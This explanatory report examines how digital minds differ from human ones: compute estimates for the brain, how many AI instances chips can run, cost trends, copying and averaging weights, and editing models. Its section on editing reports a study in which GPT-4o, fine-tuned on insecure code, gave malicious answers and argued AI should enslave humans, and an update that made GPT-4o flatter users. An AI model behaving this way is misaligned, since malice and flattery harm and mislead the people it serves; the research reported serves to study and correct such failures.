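The writer Ramez Naam thinks benchmarks give a badly misleading picture of ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the length of task that models should complete 80% of the time, extrapolated from METR's tests, with AI companies' internal data. The extrapolated length was 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because real requests are often vague and some may be impossible, which makes 80% hard to reach at any length. But researchers work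 on real requests, so Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt forecasts that assume an agent with a 27-hour benchmark result could take over the next three days of somebody's job.

This evidence makes it likely that AI is already speeding up AI research at some companies, by a factor closer to two than to ten. It does not show that other fields will speed up as much, because AI companies own the computers that run their experiments, can adopt a new tool the same day and do not need permission to act on a result.

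Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader version of this point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. METR's findings don't contradict them, since a laboratory can double its speed while hospitals, courts and schools keep changing at the same rate. Their argument would look weaker if fast minds also proved good at reorganising institutions, or if new companies run mostly by AI replaced slow ones.

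Checking results is already becoming a bottleneck. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can hand much of this checking to computer proof checkers, but doctors have no similar tool for judging a new treatment and must still wait to see whether patients improve.

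## Size, energy and number of minds

A company that doubles its stock of chips can speed up one mind's thinking, build a mind twice as large, or run twice as many minds of the old size. People often call the last two "scale", but a larger mind may think better, whereas extra minds of the same kind only do more thinking at once.

### How large one mind can be

A human brain has a volume of about 1.3 litres and uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the energy a resting body needs. Evolution could not easily make it much bigger, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis and the brain needs food every day, even during famines. Blood also has to carry away the brain's heat. A brain twice as wide would produce about eight times as much heat but have only four times the surface, so it would need more blood vessels, which take up room.

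Caesarean sections and supermarkets have relaxed the limits on head size and food. Signal delay would remain even if engineers grew the tissue in a vat. In his 2014 book, Bostrom asked how large a system could be if a signal had to cross it and return within 10 milliseconds. The trip in one direction can then take at most 5 milliseconds, so

greatest width = signal speed × 0.005 seconds.

At 120 metres per second, the speed of the fastest nerve fibres, the system can be 0.6 metres wide. At the speed of light it can be 1,500 kilometres wide, roughly the distance from London to Rome.

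With the fastest nerve fibres, signal delay would allow a ball of brain tissue 0.6 metres wide, which has more than 80 times the volume of a human brain. But most of the brain's fibres are much slower, and at 10 metres per second signal delay would limit the width to 5 centimetres, less than that of a human brain. Faster fibres have to be thicker, so a very large brain would fill up with wiring. The 0.6-metre ball would also need about 36,000 kilocalories a day, as much as 15 people eat.

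The limit of 10 milliseconds suits a brain, whose neurons take about 5 milliseconds to respond. A digital mind that thought a thousand times faster would need its signals back within 10 microseconds to stay equally well connected, so it could be only 1.5 kilometres wide. At a million times faster, it would have to fit within 1.5 metres. Engineers can use light's speed advantage over nerve signals to make a mind bigger or faster, but they can't get the full benefit of both. Signals in optical fibre travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light and lose time at every switch. Even so, a mind the size of a large data centre could stay much better connected than a brain of that size.

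It is less clear how much smarter the extra size would make a digital mind. A sperm whale's brain weighs about six times as much as a human's, but sperm whales have not developed science. AI models have improved fairly predictably as developers used more computing power to train them, though Genewein and colleagues note that such trends eventually flatten and that simple versions of them sometimes fail. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, even exponential growth in hardware will produce only steady progress. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether ability depends on computing power in this way.

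### How much computing a brain does

Bostrom roughly estimated the human brain's computing power in 1998 by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. He rounded the result to 10^17 operations per second and thought the true value could not be much higher. He also reported a lower estimate of 10^14 by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared the retina with software that finds edges in images and then scaled up to the whole brain.

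Bostrom correctly predicted that the best supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between about 2015 and 2024. Human-level AI did not arrive with the hardware, because researchers also had to develop the software.

The most thorough attempt since then is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, counted in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. He tried four methods:

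- working out how much computation it would take to model the brain's neurons and synapses well enough to do what the brain does;
- finding an artificial system that does the job of one part of the brain, such as the visual cortex, and scaling up;
- using the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit;
- using the amount of communication within the brain, which he discussed only briefly.

The energy method relies on Landauer's principle, the physical result that erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can perform at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. If every FLOP required at least one erasure, the brain could do the equivalent of at most that many FLOP per second. Carlsmith did not consider the argument conclusive, because a computation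 does not strictly have to erase anything.

He gave most weight to the method based on neurons and synapses, and found estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible. He thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance with the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21. These are estimates of what would be enough, and a well-designed program might need much less, just as a pocket calculator multiplies with far fewer parts than a person uses.

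A leading AI chip of 2025 performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Including its share of networking and cooling, it uses about 2,000 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre could run half a million such chips. The table compares these chips with a 20-watt brain.

| If matching a brain takes | One chip equals | A one-gigawatt data centre equals | Brain's operations per joule, relative to the chip's |
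|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP per second | 250 brains | 125 million brains | 0.4 times |
| 10^15 FLOP per second | 2.5 brains | 1.25 million brains | 40 times |
| 10^17 FLOP per second | One fortieth of a brain | 12,500 brains | 4,000 times |
| 10^21 FLOP per second | Almost nothing | About one brain | 40 million times |

One gigawatt would power 50 million living brains. At Carlsmith's central figure, biology is therefore about 40 times more efficient, but within the plausible range, the chip could be slightly more efficient. The brain may be vastly more efficient than any computer, but that claim relies on a number that is uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

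Besides arithmetic, a computer needs memory. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapses. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program recomputed the simulated brain's anatomy at every step. Memory also limits today's AI, though on a smaller scale. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips by their memory and the links between chips, as well as by their FLOP per second.

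### How many instances one cluster can run

Training a language model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. For each token, the computer multiplies by every weight once and adds up the results, which takes 2N operations. Backpropagation takes about 4N more. Generating text with a trained model requires only the multiplying and adding, so each new token takes 2N operations.

If training lasts T seconds, the cluster must perform 6ND/T operations per second. An instance that writes r tokens per second uses 2Nr. The number of instances that the same cluster can run is therefore

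(6ND/T) / (2Nr) = 3D/(Tr).

Suppose the training data, D, is 20 trillion tokens and training takes 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. At 10 tokens per second, about three times as fast as a person talks, the training cluster could ideally run about 700,000 instances. The number of weights cancels out because a model ten times larger needs a cluster ten times larger to finish training in the same time, and each instance then uses ten times as much compute.

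In practice the number is much lower, mainly because of memory. For a model with 100 billion weights, the training run would need about 1,400 chips if they achieved 40% of their maximum speed, and each chip would have to serve 500 instances to reach 700,000. At one byte each, the weights take up 100 of the 288 gigabytes of memory on the best chips of 2025. The other 188 must hold the data each instance stores about the text it has already read. An instance in the middle of a long task might need 10 gigabytes, so a chip has room for 18 instances instead of 500, and the whole cluster can run only about 25,000.

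Other factors lower the number further. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token but have to keep all of them in memory. Instances use part of their computing power to read documents and the results of their own actions. Chips break down, demand varies through the day, and the company will want some of the cluster to train the next model.

The number of instances could also be higher than the formula gives, because a company can run the model on other clusters besides the one that trained it. Developers also now follow initial training with extensive practice on tasks, and a cluster large enough for both can run more instances than one sized for initial training alone.

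It is debatable how much of a mind each instance is. A model with 100 billion weights that writes 10 tokens per second performs 2 × 10^12 operations per second, which is below Carlsmith's plausible range for a brain. Brains may need more because they also handle vision, balance and movement, or because neurons are inefficient at arithmetic. Or the models may think less, which would fit their uneven performance.

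Human populations grow far more slowly than the number of AI instances can. Humanity took about 48 years to grow from four billion to eight billion, and it now grows by less than 1% per year. Each new person needs about two decades of care and schooling before starting work as an engineer. An AI company can put tens of thousands of equally capable instances to work on the day training ends, and can stop them just as quickly when they have no work.

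### Where biology still uses less energy

Brains are no longer clearly more energy-efficient than computers at writing text. The imagined cluster of 1,400 chips uses about 2.8 megawatts. If it runs 25,000 instances, each uses about 110 watts, roughly as much as a whole human body. At the ideal figure of 700,000 instances, each would use 4 watts.

Brains learn far more efficiently than AI models. By the age of 25, a person's brain has used about 4,400 kilowatt-hours of energy. Training the model for 100 days takes about 6.7 million kilowatt-hours, roughly 1,500 times as much. The model is also trained on about 15 trillion words, while a 25-year-old has heard perhaps a few hundred million. No current AI training method comes close to learning language from so few words.

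But all instances share one training run. Divided among 25,000 instances, the energy it used comes to about 270 kilowatt-hours each, a sixteenth of what one person's brain has used by age 25. Biology needs far less energy to produce a single educated adult, but digital training already uses less per mind when a large number of minds can share an education.

Analogue hardware might use less energy than digital chips. To multiply two 16-bit numbers, a digital chip switches thousands of transistors, and it often uses more energy fetching the numbers from memory than multiplying them. In an analogue circuit, a resistor can do the multiplication, because the current through it equals the voltage across it times its conductance. Joining the wires adds the currents. The resistor also stores the weight as its conductance, so the circuit doesn't have to fetch it. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone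 pointed out to Carlsmith that brains also keep long-term memory and computing in the same place.

Noise limits these savings. Halving the noise in an analogue signal takes roughly four times as much energy, so analogue circuits suit only work that tolerates low precision, as neural networks often do. If the devices were also mortal computers in Hinton's sense, a company that wanted 25,000 analogue minds would have to train each one separately. It could easily use more energy on the extra training than it saved by running them on analogue hardware.

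### How fast the numbers are growing

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents the world could run on chips made from 2025 to 2027. The estimate starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI processor, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. It counts one model session working without stopping as one agent.

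They found that the chips could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running the most capable models. Because agents do not sleep or take weekends off, they would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as eight billion employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

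An hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of an employee's, though. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported testing six models on real tasks from its own office. None met its standard for employees, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities. But agents often work much faster than people, so counting hours could also understate how much they get done.

Genewein and colleagues take a longer view and estimate the growth of effective compute, the amount of computation available after adjusting for better algorithms. They multiply three yearly rates from roughly the past decade:

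1. Better hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar.
2. Companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware.
3. Better algorithms need only about a third as much computation for the same result.

The product is 11.25, rounded down to ten. Ten years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion. For every instance that could run at the start, ten billion could then run, which is more than the number of people alive.

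They also calculate that if spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of running a fixed task by at least a factor of four every year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They expect the kinds of mental work that AI can already do to become a commodity even if the best models stop improving.

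Prices have fallen even faster than that. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. It fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls about 75-fold per year when a level of performance is new, but less than fivefold per year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can at first charge extra for something nobody else offers. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than cheaper computation.

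Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier findings of yearly declines ranging from about threefold on one mathematics competition to a thousandfold at some performance levels. Genewein and colleagues report that the paper's own estimate is five- to tenfold.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the least encouraging figures. Zhu collected 21,024 advertised prices for 3,208 models and used benchmark scores to adjust them for quality. The adjusted price per token fell by 0.73 log points per year, or roughly half. This may differ from Roodman and Bye's figure partly because they follow only the cheapest model at each level, while Zhu's index covers the wider market. The index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the yearly decline by 0.49 log points, though it hardly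 changed the ranking of the models.

Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models write many more tokens while they reason. Old models get cheaper to run, but many customers would rather have one better mind than ten cheap ones. In a contest, such as defending a computer network against attackers with good AI, they may have little choice but to use the better one. The number of digital minds could then grow much more slowly than effective compute.

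### Chips, electricity and money

One company in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and demand still exceeds supply. The total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has nonetheless grown by about 3.3 times per year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, reports that the capacity sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times per year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will slow to match it, because older chips will make up a smaller share of the total.

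The number of agents that the world's chips can run can grow faster than the chips' raw computing capacity. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times, compared with only 2.6 times for raw computing capacity. Growth of 4.6 times per year doubles the number of agents about every five and a half months. This rate can continue only while chip designers keep finding large improvements in memory and communication.

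These chips are more geographically concentrated than people are. About 72% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The United States has about 4% of the world's people.

Electricity sets a looser limit, though a data centre may have to wait years for a new power line. All living human brains together use about 160 gigawatts, while the world's power stations produce about 3,500 on average. If all of that output ran 2025 AI chips, they could do the arithmetic of about 4.4 billion brains, based on Carlsmith's central estimate of one brain's computation. More efficient chips would raise that number. But if energy efficiency improved by 40% per year while computing capacity multiplied by 2.5, electricity use would still multiply by about 1.8 each year, or by more than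 300 in a decade.

Money will probably run out sooner. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion per year. If it kept growing by 2.5 times per year, it would reach about $98 trillion in five years, not far below what the world economy now produces in a year, and over $9,000 trillion in ten. Genewein and colleagues' ten-billion-fold increase includes an almost 10,000-fold increase in spending, so that scenario is impossible unless AI makes the economy grow at an extraordinary rate. Their more cautious scenario, in which running costs fall about a million-fold, avoids this problem, but it still assumes that algorithms and hardware will improve for another ten years as they did in the last ten.

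A company can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the industry's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion per year on computing by the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. Once a few companies use most of the world's chip supply, they can grow only as fast as the supply does.

The number of working agents also depends on demand. According to Li and Bye, if even a fifth of the new chips served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion per year. At their recent rate of growth, the leading developers would earn only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Either sales will have to grow even faster, or prices will fall and some agents will have no work. For now, supply is short. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appeared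 to be growing much faster than supply.

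## Copying, editing and sharing what is learned

AI instances can multiply much faster than people because each new instance starts with everything the original has learned.

### What a copy contains

Four kinds of data determine what an instance of a language model does next:

- the weights, which hold what the model learned in training;
- the code that runs them, including settings such as how much randomness goes into choosing words;
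- the working memory, meaning the text that the instance has read and written so far and the intermediate results that the chips keep about it;
- stored records, such as files, instructions and notes from earlier conversations.

Two instances that match in all four and draw the same random numbers will respond identically to the same input, apart from rounding differences. Operators rarely need such a complete match. When two people open the same chatbot, they usually get instances with the same weights and code but separate working memories. Both instances can use French and make the same mistakes in geometry, but neither has access to the other's conversation. They have much more in common than identical twins, who share their genes but must each learn French.

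How much to copy depends on the purpose. An employer who wants another translator needs only the weights and code. An operator moving a half-finished project to another machine also needs the working memory and records, but these are small. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up two terabytes, while the text of a long conversation fits into a few megabytes. A machine that already has the weights can recalculate the intermediate results by rereading that text. An emulated brain's knowledge probably could not be separated as cleanly from its working memory, because the synapses that hold the knowledge would keep changing as it thought.

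Human reproduction passes on much less than copying a digital system does. A child gets a shuffled half of each parent's genes and nothing that either parent has learned, so a surgeon's daughter has to learn surgery from the beginning, like everyone else. Her parents can teach her what they know only through speech, writing, demonstration and practice.

### Averaging what the copies learn

Geoffrey Hinton thinks the most important advantage of identical digital minds is that they can pool what they learn. Each copy trains on different data and calculates how its weights should change. The copies then exchange these changes, and all apply the average. Hinton calls this "very democratic" in an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. He says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

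The method works because of a simple fact about gradients, the lists that backpropagation produces of how each weight affects the error. If M copies have the same weights w, and copy m has error L_m on its own data, the gradient of their average error is

∇L(w) = (1/M) × (∇L_1(w) + ... + ∇L_M(w)).

If a thousand copies of a model each read a different document and then average their gradients, they end up with the same weights as one model that took a single step on all thousand documents. Developers train large models this way, averaging gradients across many copies after every step.

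Averaging is only approximate if the copies take more than one step alone. After the first step their weights differ, so each copy calculates its next change from a different starting point. A training method called DiLoCo reduces communication by having each copy take many steps alone before sending its total change to be combined with the others. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), communicating once every H steps cuts the number of exchanges by a factor of about H, but makes the copies' work harder to combine well.

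Copies of a model can learn from different data and combine what they learn with very little loss in performance. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to nine billion weights as eight separate learners, each with its own share of the data. They divided the weights into 24 groups and combined each group across the learners once every 24 steps. A five-billion-weight model trained this way on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on a set of text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for one trained in the ordinary way. Their scores on image benchmarks were equally close. The separate learners needed about a hundredth as much communication as ordinary training.

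The eight learners also coped better with broken hardware. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, ordinary training spent 58% of its time on useful work, while the eight learners spent 88% because a failure stopped only one of them. A learner that had missed a long stretch of training could catch up by copying another's current state, which a human student who has missed classes cannot do.

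Hinton's argument also depends on the copies being able to study different things, because pooling what they learn would add little if they all learned the same thing. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that methods like DiLoCo work about as well when the copies train on different kinds of data, and still work when only some of the copies can exchange changes at a given moment.

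### Forty seconds or 13,000 years

A trillion weights at 16 bits each come to 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 400 billion bits per second, which is ordinary in an AI data centre, sends them in 40 seconds. Speaking the same number of bits at 39 bits per second, a measured rate of human speech, would take about 13,000 years without a break.

The speech rate comes from CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a study in which ten native speakers of each of 17 languages read 15 short texts aloud. The researchers multiplied the number of syllables per second by the information in each syllable, which is higher when the syllable is harder to predict from the one before. Spanish speakers use faster, more predictable syllables than Vietnamese speakers, but both convey about 39 bits per second. The real rate of new information is probably lower, because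 a listener who follows the meaning can predict much more than the previous syllable alone allows. At Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second, conveying the file would take about 51,000 years.

The figure of 16 bits per weight overstates how much a model knows. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on random data, which has no patterns to generalise from, so a model can do better than chance only by memorising it. As the researchers added data, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range of such estimates at 2 to 4 bits per weight. It also cites a calculation that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a huge public database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

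Copies can also round off the changes they send. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated four sites training one model together over long-distance optical fibre. On a small task, sending 5 bits per weight worked almost as well as a perfect link. A small language model early in its training needed only about 1 bit per weight, which happens to match Hinton's remark that copies with a trillion connections would exchange around a trillion bits. Nobody has measured how many bits a large model needs late in training, when the remaining improvements are subtler.

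| What someone sends | Bits | Over a 400-gigabit link | By speech at 39 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights, 16 bits each | 16 trillion | 40 seconds | 13,000 years |
| A change to each weight, 5 bits each | 5 trillion | 12.5 seconds | 4,100 years |
| What the weights can memorise, 3.6 bits each | 3.6 trillion | 9 seconds | 2,900 years |
| A change to each weight, 1 bit each | 1 trillion | 2.5 seconds | 810 years |
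| Everything teachers could say in 12,000 hours of school | 1.7 billion | 4 thousandths of a second | 12,000 hours |

The link is about ten billion times faster than speech. Hinton's claim in the University of Bristol abstract, that digital minds are "millions of times more efficient" at sharing information, is more modest. A smaller ratio may well be fairer, because listeners already know much of what is in the weights, such as grammar, and a good teacher says only what is new. But speech conveys skills poorly. An audience still can't play the violin after an hour-long lecture on it, whereas a copy that receives the right weights can use the skill at once.

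### When sharing fails

Averaging two networks' weights works only if their units are arranged in the same order. Suppose unit 7 in one network responds to French and unit 8 to computer code, while a separately trained network has them the other way round. Both networks work well, but averaging their weights will produce two units that respond weakly to both French and code, and neither will work properly. A layer's n units can be arranged in n! orders without changing what the network does, so two networks trained from different random starting points will almost never have the same arrangement. Copies of one network start with the same arrangement, though they can lose this advantage if they train separately for too long.

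Small transmission errors can also make copies diverge. In one of Reddy's tests, each site received the shared change with slightly different errors. Compared with error-free transmission, the copies' final error was 0.8% higher after 40 rounds of exchange and 28.6% higher after 640. Sending every site an exact copy every ten rounds almost eliminated the problem. The copies could tolerate errors in the shared change only if they all received the same errors.

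Models that don't match can still teach each other by having one imitate the other's outputs, as mortal computers would have to do. This is less efficient than averaging but much faster than human schooling, because the teacher model can generate millions of examples.

Digital minds can also share recordings of what they saw and did, but Genewein and colleagues caution that a mind may not learn from another's recordings what it would learn by acting itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), which they cite, illustrates the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A learner who studies recordings of the expert, but doesn't know what the expert knew, sees that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the learner has to choose, it picks a box at random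 and is then certain that it will find the prize, although the chance is one half.

The learner has treated its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, but only the expert's choice was evidence, because the expert knew. The learner uses P(prize | box 1), the probability of a prize given that somebody in the recordings opened box 1, which is 1. It should use P(prize | do(box 1)), the probability of a prize if it opens box 1 without knowing where the prize is, which is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues show that learners can avoid this mistake by treating their own actions as interventions and learning only from the results.

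This is more of a problem for recordings than for averaging, because when copies average their weight changes, each copy works out the change from its own actions, using everything it knew at the time. A recording would also be safe if it included whatever the expert had relied on. Digital minds can often record that, whereas a human surgeon who narrates an operation leaves out most of what guides her hands.

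### Backup, pausing and branching

Genewein and colleagues point out that digital minds would be well suited to long space journeys because they could be paused. They also imagine giving one instance many lifetimes of simulated experience in a speciality, then starting as many copies as customers want.

Backing up a mind is harder if it is spread over many computers. One computer might save its part just before sending a message, and another might save its part just after receiving it. When the operator restores both, the second has a message that the first has no record of sending, and the first may send it again. Douillard and colleagues use an algorithm from 1985 that coordinates the saves so that the parts are consistent with each other. Their system also logs the order of events, so engineers can replay a training run exactly and find where it went wrong.

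Branching means starting two or more copies from the same saved state and letting them develop differently. A digital researcher who couldn't choose between two approaches could try both and keep the better result. Psychologists could also run experiments that are impossible with people, such as putting one mind through the same negotiation a thousand times, with one word changed each time and no memory of earlier attempts.

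Rolling a digital mind back to an earlier state can undo bad training or a bad decision about how to think, but it can't undo what the mind has already done in the world. If an instance emails a client and its operator then restores yesterday's version, that version will have no memory of the email and may send another that contradicts it.

### Editing and its side effects

The usual way to edit an AI model is fine-tuning, or training it further on a small set of examples. Engineers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured how much random text such adapters could store. An adapter for one model of 1.5 billion weights stored 2 bits per added weight, and its real capacity may be higher. At that rate, an adapter with ten million weights could hold 20 million bits. A person would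 need to talk non-stop for about six days to pass on that much. The adapter's file would be about 20 megabytes, so a company could give a new speciality to thousands of instances in seconds.

Fine-tuning can change more than engineers intend. In 2025 Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no malicious answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a security class. The original training had apparently taught the model a coding habit and also made it more like the kind of character who would secretly sabotage someone's program.

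OpenAI's researchers later found a pattern of internal activity in such models that corresponded to a malicious character. They could mostly reverse the damage by fine-tuning the models on a few hundred good examples. But an engineer has to notice the problem before fixing it, and tests of the model's coding would not have revealed a change in its views on slavery.

Engineers can also change a model's internal features directly. The network's activity at a given moment can be described by a long list of numbers, a, and a feature here is a direction v in the space of such lists. Adding cv to a strengthens the feature if c is positive and weakens it if c is negative. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, which then brought up the bridge in almost every conversation and sometimes described itself as the bridge.

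Weakening a harmful feature can also weaken useful ones, because networks store many concepts in overlapping directions. In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues found directions for traits such as malice and flattery. Subtracting these directions from a model that had acquired the traits through bad training data improved its behavior but made it worse at general knowledge questions. Adding the directions during training worked better. Training then changed the weights less to produce the traits, because the added directions already supplied them, and the model kept most of its abilities once the researchers removed the directions.

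A third way to edit is to merge models. If two models were fine-tuned from the same original for different skills, an engineer can add both sets of weight changes to the original, which sometimes produces a model with both skills. Merging tends to work best when the changes are small and mostly affect different weights. If one skill requires raising a weight by 0.3 and the other requires lowering it by 0.3, the merged model gets neither change.

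People cannot edit what they know as directly as digital systems can, but learning something is also less likely to change them in unintended ways. For example, students who are taught how burglars pick locks do not usually become burglars.

### Learning on the job

Digital minds are very well suited to pooling experience, but today's models do little of it while they work. Most keep the same weights until their developer releases a new version. An instance can learn a company's filing system within a conversation by keeping the details in its working memory, and many products let it write notes for later sessions. But reading notes does not change the weights, so reading a thousand pages of advice about a program is not equivalent to having weights that have changed through a thousand hours of working on it.

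Some narrow tasks are exceptions. In 2025 the coding company Cursor described retraining the model behind its autocomplete tool several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accepted. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. This comes close to what Hinton describes, because programmers' responses to one copy's suggestions could improve every copy within hours. Autocomplete is unusually easy to learn from, though, because each suggestion gets clear feedback within seconds.

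Training can go wrong when the quality of an answer is harder to judge. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with several changes, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI thought the ratings had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery. The company restored the earlier version within days, which it could not have done with human workers who had picked up the same habit.

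Noema's *AI Is Evolving* predicts that the separation between training and running a model is temporary, and that more sophisticated AI will learn continuously, as people do. But keeping them separate has practical advantages. Operators save a lot by serving many conversations with one set of weights. If every instance had its own weights, they would lose that saving. The instances would also become less alike, so their changes would be harder to average and a safety test of one would reveal less about the others. Small adapters avoid some of the cost but can store less. A developer can instead collect experience from all the instances and train the next version on it, which keeps the copies identical but delays any improvement by weeks or months.

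### Reproduction and the difficulty of counting

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider how copying would affect a society in which some digital minds had moral status, meaning that their interests mattered for their own sake. They point out that such minds could reproduce as fast as somebody could pay for hardware, so population changes that take humans centuries could happen in a fraction of a human lifetime. A fully educated copy of the newest edition could immediately replace a deleted mind, whereas human parents wait nine months for a helpless baby. Owners would therefore have a financial reason to keep replacing old minds with better ones.

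The result might be enormous numbers of short-lived digital minds. They would be mature from the start and able to live indefinitely, but most would last only as long as running them was the best use of their chips. If it is unfair to die young when others live long, these minds might have a strong claim to help with staying alive.

Ordinary welfare policies would be hard to apply to both people and digital minds. Suppose a government has $10 billion a month for a basic income, enough to pay $1,000 to each of ten million citizens. If it had to include 990 million digital minds equally, each recipient would get $10, which might support a digital mind but not a person. People would get even less if the money went to whoever would benefit most from it. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. The government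 would have to treat people and digital minds unequally or limit how fast digital minds reproduce. People would consider either policy a serious injustice if it were applied to them.

Elections raise the same problem, since anyone with enough money could create a majority by copying digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom argue that restrictions need not single out digital minds. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit reproduction too, perhaps by requiring parents to put up enough money to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves, a constitution might require the original to share one vote with all the duplicates, so that making copies would bring no political advantage.

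Sharing votes requires a rule about who is a copy of whom, and a good rule is hard to find. If officials count instances, a company can easily change the total by starting or stopping some. If they count sets of weights, a million instances count as one individual, even if some have spent years accumulating different notes and commitments. Officials could count an instance separately once it has diverged far enough from the others, but any threshold would be arbitrary, and a company that wanted more votes would make its instances diverge. Shulman and Bostrom leave it open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one.

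Whether copies count as one person or many also affects how bad it is to delete one. If a thousand copies are one person, deleting a copy that started this morning is more like forgetting the morning than dying, but if they are a thousand people, it is a death. An owner who deletes copies every evening benefits if people accept the first view.

The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the argument mixes up two claims. Shulman and Bostrom define a "super-beneficiary" as a being that gets far more well-being out of resources than a human does. But their first reason for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds will be numerous, and a large group can outweigh humanity even if no member benefits more than a human would. The objection is correct about the definition. In practice, the distinction matters less for copies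 than for other large groups, because one person may count a million copies as a single super-beneficiary and another may count them as a million ordinary beneficiaries.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. If digital minds made the world rich enough, people might find their tiny share almost as good as having everything, while total well-being would be close to the maximum. The bargain would be hard to keep once humans were heavily outnumbered. One suggestion is to create a majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it, but deciding in advance what somebody will want raises its own ethical problems.

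### Shared flaws and theft

Copying reproduces mistakes as accurately as skills. A surgeon with a dangerous blind spot harms only their own patients. A model that makes a disastrous mistake in one conversation out of a million will make about 100 of them a day if its instances hold 100 million conversations a day. Similarly, Gros Michel banana plants were genetically almost identical, so nearly all of them were vulnerable to the same fungus, which ended the variety as a major export crop in the twentieth century.

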